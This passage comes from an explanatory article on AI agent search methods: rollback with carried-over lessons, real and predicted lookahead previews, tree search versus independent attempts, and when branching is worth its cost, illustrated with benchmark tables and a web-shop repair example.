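If the reviewer decides to go back, the model first narrows down the steps that probably caused the failure. It then looks for the latest checkpoint among them where the obstacle is gone, because going back further would throw away good work.

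RIR also restricts what the agent may carry over. Its memory holds the goal, general facts about the environment, what earlier attempts achieved, and why the last one failed. It leaves out any description of the current state, which the agent must read from the restored environment. For the web shop, the memory could record that upgrading the library breaks the basket page, but not that the new library is installed.

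Yu and colleagues compared RIR with five other methods on household tasks (ALFWorld), simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld) and research questions that require tools (GAIA). The table gives the average success rate across the three benchmarks. ReAct takes one action at a time and never goes back, Reflexion adds written lessons to the context without restoring the environment, and LATS is the Monte Carlo tree search described earlier.

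| Model | ReAct | Reflexion | LATS | RIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 39.2% | 43.9% | 37.6% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.9% | 58.1% | 53.3% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.9% | 73.5% | 67.3% | 76.5% |

RIR had the highest success rate in eight of the nine combinations of model and test. The exception was GAIA with Qwen3.8-27B, where Reflexion solved 52.6% and RIR 50.7%. Yu and colleagues suggest that the limit of 24 steps left too little room to benefit from going back. The other two methods, Self-Refine and GA-Rollback, never had the best average. GA-Rollback also restores earlier states, and on ScienceWorld it went back about three times per task, compared with about once for RIR.

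Restoring the environment and keeping the lessons helped much more together than separately. On ScienceWorld with DeepSeek-V3, ReAct solved 67.9% of tasks. Restoring without lessons raised this to 69.4%, and lessons without restoring raised it to 70.5%. RIR, which does both, reached 76.8%. The timing of reviews also mattered, since with reviews at fixed intervals the agent restored more often but solved only 69.0%.

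In these tests, rolling back without lessons was slightly better than never rolling back, but in AgentRewind's tests it was clearly worse. MettleBench's stopping rule may explain part of the difference, because an agent that keeps making the same mistake there soon runs out of submissions. The two systems haven't been compared directly.

Neither experiment covers effects that survive the rollback. A memory without claims about the current state keeps the agent from relying on a library that is no longer installed, but it could omit a $50 test charge that is still on a customer's card. If the agent doesn't know about the charge, it won't refund it and may make another. The harness is better placed than the model to track such effects because it can log every call that leaves the machine. After rolling back the library branch, it could add a note that the upgrade broke the basket page, the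 old library is back, and the $50 charge still needs a refund.

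## Does looking ahead in the real environment earn its cost?

A search can be a poor use of money even when it restores every state correctly, because each branch takes model calls, machine time and waiting time that the operator could use in other ways. Sceptics argue that a better model, better instructions or a few independent attempts bring the same gain with a much simpler system.

### Simpler ways to raise the score

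The sceptics have a strong case on OSWorld, the suite of desktop tasks. The easiest way to solve more tasks is to use a newer model. In tests that Nguyen and colleagues published in November 2026, the open model Qwen3-VL-32B solved 44.9% of tasks when it took one action at a time. Qwen3.8-27B, a newer and slightly smaller model from the same family, solved 65.7%.

A simpler harness can help almost as much. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) built Agent S3 by removing the separate planner from an earlier agent and letting it write code where that was easier than clicking. With GPT-5, these changes raised success from 48.8% to 62.6% and cut average time per task by 62%. When Agent S3 made ten independent attempts at each task and a judge picked one, success rose to 69.9%.

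The table compares these gains with the best result Nguyen and colleagues got from lookahead without a tutorial, under the same 50-step limit.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Newer model, one action at a time | 44.9% | 65.7% |
| Simpler harness that can write code (GPT-5) | 48.8% | 62.6% |
| A tutorial for the agent and its judge (Qwen3-VL-32B) | 47.4% | 57.4% |
| Ten attempts instead of one (GPT-5) | 62.6% | 69.9% |
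| Real lookahead, two steps ahead (Qwen3-VL-32B) | 47.4% | 50.6% |

The rows come from different harnesses and step limits, so they give only a rough idea of relative size. Only the last change requires the system to save and restore a machine mid-task.

An operator could make the other changes and also add search, so the question is whether lookahead still helps an agent that already has good instructions and a judge.

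### True previews on 360 desktop tasks

To answer this, Nguyen and colleagues separately tested the tutorials, judge and predictions that R-WoM had combined. At each step, a model proposed three actions, then acted as judge and chose one. The judge received either no preview, a written prediction of each action's result, or real screenshots of that result.

The real screenshots came from copies of the virtual machine:

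1. The system saved the machine's memory and disk while the model was proposing actions.
2. It loaded a separate full copy of both into each of three other virtual machines.
3. Each of these performed one of the proposed actions. To look further ahead, the model then chose up to two more actions on each machine, based on what had happened there.
4. The judge compared the resulting screenshots.
5. The original machine performed only the first action of the winning branch, and the system discarded the rest.

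These previews were more accurate than any world model is likely to be. Fewer than 1% of about 238,000 states differed between the preview and the original machine, mostly because a web page's advertisements or colors had changed.

Each of the 360 tasks also had a tutorial. For 110 tasks, the tutorial was a web article that a person had followed successfully. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the other 250 tutorials after searching the web and looking at the starting screen. The table shows the share of tasks solved within 50 steps when both the agent and the judge had the tutorial, averaged over three runs.

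| What the judge saw | Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| No preview | 57.4% | 71.0% |
| Written prediction, one to three steps ahead | 51.5–54.0% | 70.2–71.7% |
| True preview, one step ahead | 57.5% | 70.7% |
| True preview, two steps ahead | 57.7% | 70.1% |
| True preview, three steps ahead | 58.0% | 72.3% |

With a tutorial, true previews added almost nothing over the judge without previews, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The results were similar on ScienceBoard, a suite of scientific software tasks, where Qwen3.8-27B solved 48.3% of tasks without previews and 49.1–49.9% with them.

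Without a tutorial, previews did help, but only if they looked far enough ahead. With Qwen3-VL-32B, looking two steps ahead added 4.2 percentage points with a 15-step limit and 3.2 points with a 50-step limit. Looking one step ahead changed the results by +0.9 and −0.6 points, respectively. The two-step gain may be smaller at 50 steps because an agent with more time can discover a mistake on the real machine and correct it.

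The tutorials may have helped partly because a stronger model wrote most of them, but that doesn't seem to explain why previews didn't help. On the 110 tasks with human-checked articles, Qwen3-VL-32B solved 74.5% without previews and 72.6–75.3% with them.

The study is strong evidence against adding a short preview at every step of a well-documented task. It says less about other kinds of search:

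- **No backtracking.** The agent never returned to an earlier state of the real task, so the study doesn't test a deep tree that can abandon a bad path after ten steps.
- **One model in both roles.** The models were all open ones from the Qwen family, and each judged its own proposals without any training for that job. A stronger judge might make better use of the same screenshots.
- **Small gains could be hidden.** The 57.4% result had a standard deviation of 3.6 points across runs, so the study could easily have missed a gain of a point or two.
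- **No measure of harm.** A preview that stops an agent from deleting the wrong folder is valuable even if the agent would have failed the task anyway.

### The judge sets the limit

To find out why perfect previews helped so little, Nguyen and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash sort 2,116 failed attempts by cause. The agent most often failed because it misjudged whether the task was complete. The next most common cause was the judge misreading how much progress a preview showed. In one task, the agent used a keyboard shortcut to reopen a closed browser tab, as required, but the judge then chose the same shortcut again instead of declaring the task finished. In another, the judge noted that scrolling had brought no visible progress but still recommended more scrolling.

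A model assigned these causes, so some are probably wrong, although it agreed with the researchers on the main cause in 90% of the cases they labelled themselves. The finding also fits Koh and colleagues' earlier result that their search solved more tasks with a perfect judge.

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, had already measured how accurate a judge needs to be. They compared each proposed database query or math program with the correct answer, then reversed a set share of the verdicts. Tree search needed a judge at least 90% accurate to clearly beat re-ranking a few complete answers. At 80% or below, it did worse than re-ranking, and it took at least 10–20 times as long. GPT-4 Turbo picked the correct program from a pair about 76% of the time for database queries and 94% for math.

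These tests used models that are now old, and the answers were short programs rather than actions on a live machine. The problem still applies, because a tree search relies on its judge many times, not just once as re-ranking does. If each verdict is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, five verdicts in a row are all correct only 59% of the time. The search can recover from some of these errors by returning to an earlier state, but only if a later verdict reveals them.

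Newer tests also show how much success depends on the judge when the attempts are equally good. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues collected ten attempts per task from GPT-5 Mini, which succeeded 49.8% of the time on average. A judge that scored each attempt separately picked a successful attempt for 50.4% of tasks, while one that compared short accounts of what each attempt had changed on the screen did so for 60.2%.

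Adding variety to the attempts doesn't help if the judge can't pick out the successful ones. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues combined one attempt from each of four models, at least one succeeded on 80.5% of tasks, but the judge's choice succeeded on only 68.4%. With two attempts each from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, at least one succeeded on slightly fewer tasks (79.1%), but the judge's choice succeeded on more (71.6%).

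On phone tasks, Tang, Zhou and colleagues varied only the judge, keeping the proposed actions and predicted screens fixed. The predictions lowered accuracy by 1.4 points when the judge was the small model that had proposed the actions. With larger models as judges, accuracy rose slightly, by 2.5 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This supports the objection that Nguyen and colleagues' judges were too weak to benefit, though even the strongest judge gained little.

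Some models don't benefit from accurate previews of their actions. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* gave nine models the option of testing actions in an exact copy of a game or simulated robot task. Average success fell for six of them, and GPT-5 improved only from 47% to 48%. Forcing the models to test every action made the results even worse. Agents often kept testing and replanning without making progress.

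Generating more options without a better way to choose among them can lower an agent's success rate. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), an agent proposed several actions at each step and performed the most frequent one. Its success rate on Online-Mind2Web fell from 22.6% with one proposal to 15.1% with 20, probably because votes split between different wordings of the same action. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, finds that using roughly 20–30% of computation for evaluation gives reliable gains across studies.

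### Search against independent attempts

A fair comparison would give tree search and best-of-N the same budget. No one seems to have run a strict test of this kind on a live desktop with one of today's strongest models. Tang and colleagues' Agent Alpha beat best-of-3 with the same model, but took more than three times as long on the tasks it solved.

The closest evidence on desktops comes from Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, who studied how to divide a total budget of steps among attempts. With a small budget, a single attempt did best, because splitting the steps left each attempt too few to finish the task. Four attempts sharing 200 steps beat a single attempt with 100 by about 4 points, and ten attempts sharing 1,000 steps gained about 6. Each attempt with GPT-5 cost about $0.72. Having the judge choose among ten attempts added about $0.03, plus the cost of preparing the accounts of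 the attempts that it read.

Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, compared long agent sessions with what independent attempts would achieve in theory. Suppose one person makes ten attempts and another makes one, all equally skilled. Each of the 11 attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the first person wins 10 times out of 11. On the Elo scale used for chess ratings, that is a lead of 400 points. More generally, the best of n attempts leads the best of m by

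400 · log₁₀(n / m)

Independent attempts therefore gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in computation. An agent that learns from its earlier work should gain more.

Liu and colleagues tested four agents, including Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.8, on 14 problems for which a program scores every submission. Several agents at first improved faster than the 400-point rate, but by 100 million tokens all four were improving more slowly than that in the combined results, so starting afresh would have gained more than continuing.

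Splitting the token budget across sessions helped, but only up to a point. On one packing puzzle, three sessions that shared 100 million tokens beat a single long session by 264 points and ten short sessions by 355, which corresponds to winning about 82% and 89% of comparisons. The agents decided for themselves when to revise or backtrack, so the results don't directly measure tree search, but they suggest that a search should sometimes return to the start, even when it has saved many later states.

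Tree search did far better in a test where a program evaluated the results. *Evaluator-in-the-Loop Monte Carlo Tree Search via LLM Agents for Motif Scaffolding* (2026) used it to design proteins that hold a required fragment in the right shape. With the same model and 100 evaluated designs per task, independent generation succeeded on 6.1% of tasks and tree search on 88.6%. Part of the gap comes from feedback, since independent generation made no use of earlier results. A search that repeatedly revises one design, without a tree, would also use this feedback.

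*R²-Searcher* (2026) calculates how much tree search saves by not repeating the early part of an attempt. If the attempt has D steps and costs B, and new branches start at random points along it, finishing one costs on average

B · (D − 1) / (2D)

For a 20-step task, this is 47.5% of the resources a new attempt needs. In the paper's training method, sharing the steps before a branching point yields about 1.5 times as many complete attempts for the same budget. The formula leaves out the resources needed to save, restore and judge states. Branches are also less varied than fresh attempts, and they inherit any mistake the agent made before the branching point.

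### When a search pays

Whether a search pays depends on three things: how often the options include a good action, how often the judge picks it, and what the branches cost. Let p be the chance that the agent's first choice is good, c the chance that at least one of K candidates is good, and j the chance that the judge picks a good one when there is one. The search makes a good choice with probability c · j. If a good choice is worth V more than a bad one, and each branch costs b, the search pays when

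V · (c · j − p) > K · b

The cost b includes the branch's model calls, the judge's share of the work, machine time, and any delay. Even if b were zero, search would help only when j is greater than p / c.

In phone tests by Tang, Zhou and colleagues, the agent's first choice matched a recorded correct action 43.8% of the time, and at least one of up to three candidates matched 56.1% of the time. To improve on the first choice, the judge therefore had to pick correctly in more than 78% of the cases where a correct candidate was available (43.8 / 56.1). Their trained judge was right in 89% of those cases, which raised accuracy to 50.1%, about half of the possible gain.

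Lookahead has less room to help as models improve. If the first choice is good 90% of the time and the candidates include a good one 95% of the time, the judge has to pick a good one in almost 95% of those cases just to match the first choice. In complete phone tasks, the same trained judge added 16.4 points to the weakest of three models and 5.8 to the strongest.

The overhead of branching depends heavily on the system. When Nguyen and colleagues had their agent look three steps ahead, it performed up to nine trial actions to choose one real action. That took eight model calls instead of two, not counting those that located buttons on the screen. Each task also needed four virtual machines instead of one. DeltaBox would greatly reduce the overhead of restores in a coding environment, but not the number of model calls.

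### A case where it pays

In one ScienceBoard task, the agent had five actions to travel to Neptune in Celestia, a program that simulates space. The tutorial listed three ways to get there after selecting the planet: press G, double-click, or right-click and choose from a menu. Only the right-click worked, because the tutorial left out a click that the other two needed first. Without previews, the agent pressed G, nothing useful happened, and it ran out of actions. With previews, it tried all three on copies of the machine, chose the one that worked, and finished in four actions.

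The web shop's repair has similar features. As a rough estimate, suppose the agent's first choice of repair is right 40% of the time, and the three candidates include a sound one 95% of the time. When they do, a test order and a visit to the basket page identify it 95% of the time. The search then raises the chance of a good choice from 40% to about 90%. If putting a bad repair live would cost the shop $200 in lost orders, the search is worth about $100 on average.

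Suppose each branch needs 15 model calls at 3 cents each, so three branches cost $1.35. If they run in parallel for five minutes, and the broken checkout loses $2 in orders each minute, the delay costs another $10. The search is still clearly worth the money, as long as the system stages the email and the branches don't charge real customers.

The shop may not need a deep tree. Three independent attempts could test the same repairs, although each would have to diagnose the fault again. If the diagnosis takes 20 model calls, branching after it saves 40 calls, or $1.20. The saving would matter more if the diagnosis took an hour of computation, but it wouldn't matter if the diagnosis was wrong.

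### A case where it doesn't

Suppose an agent with a good tutorial has to change a browser's default search engine. Its first choice at each step is right 97% of the time, and three candidates include a right one 99% of the time. A judge that picks a right candidate 96% of the time when there is one would lower the chance of a good choice to about 95%. The search would therefore make the agent less accurate even if it took no extra time or compute. To break even, the judge would have to be right about 98% of the time.

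A wrong click also does little harm, because the agent can usually correct it with one more click. Even a perfect judge would raise the chance of a correct click by only two percentage points. If a wrong click wastes 5 cents of model calls, that improvement is worth a tenth of a cent per step, which is less than one extra model call at the price above.

Most long tasks contain steps of both kinds, so an agent doesn't need to search at every step. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026) describes a gate that controls whether the agent searches at each step. With such a gate, the agent in the web shop could read logs and open files without branching, then start a search when it has to choose a repair. The gate has to be accurate, because an agent that is confidently wrong may skip a search that would have helped.
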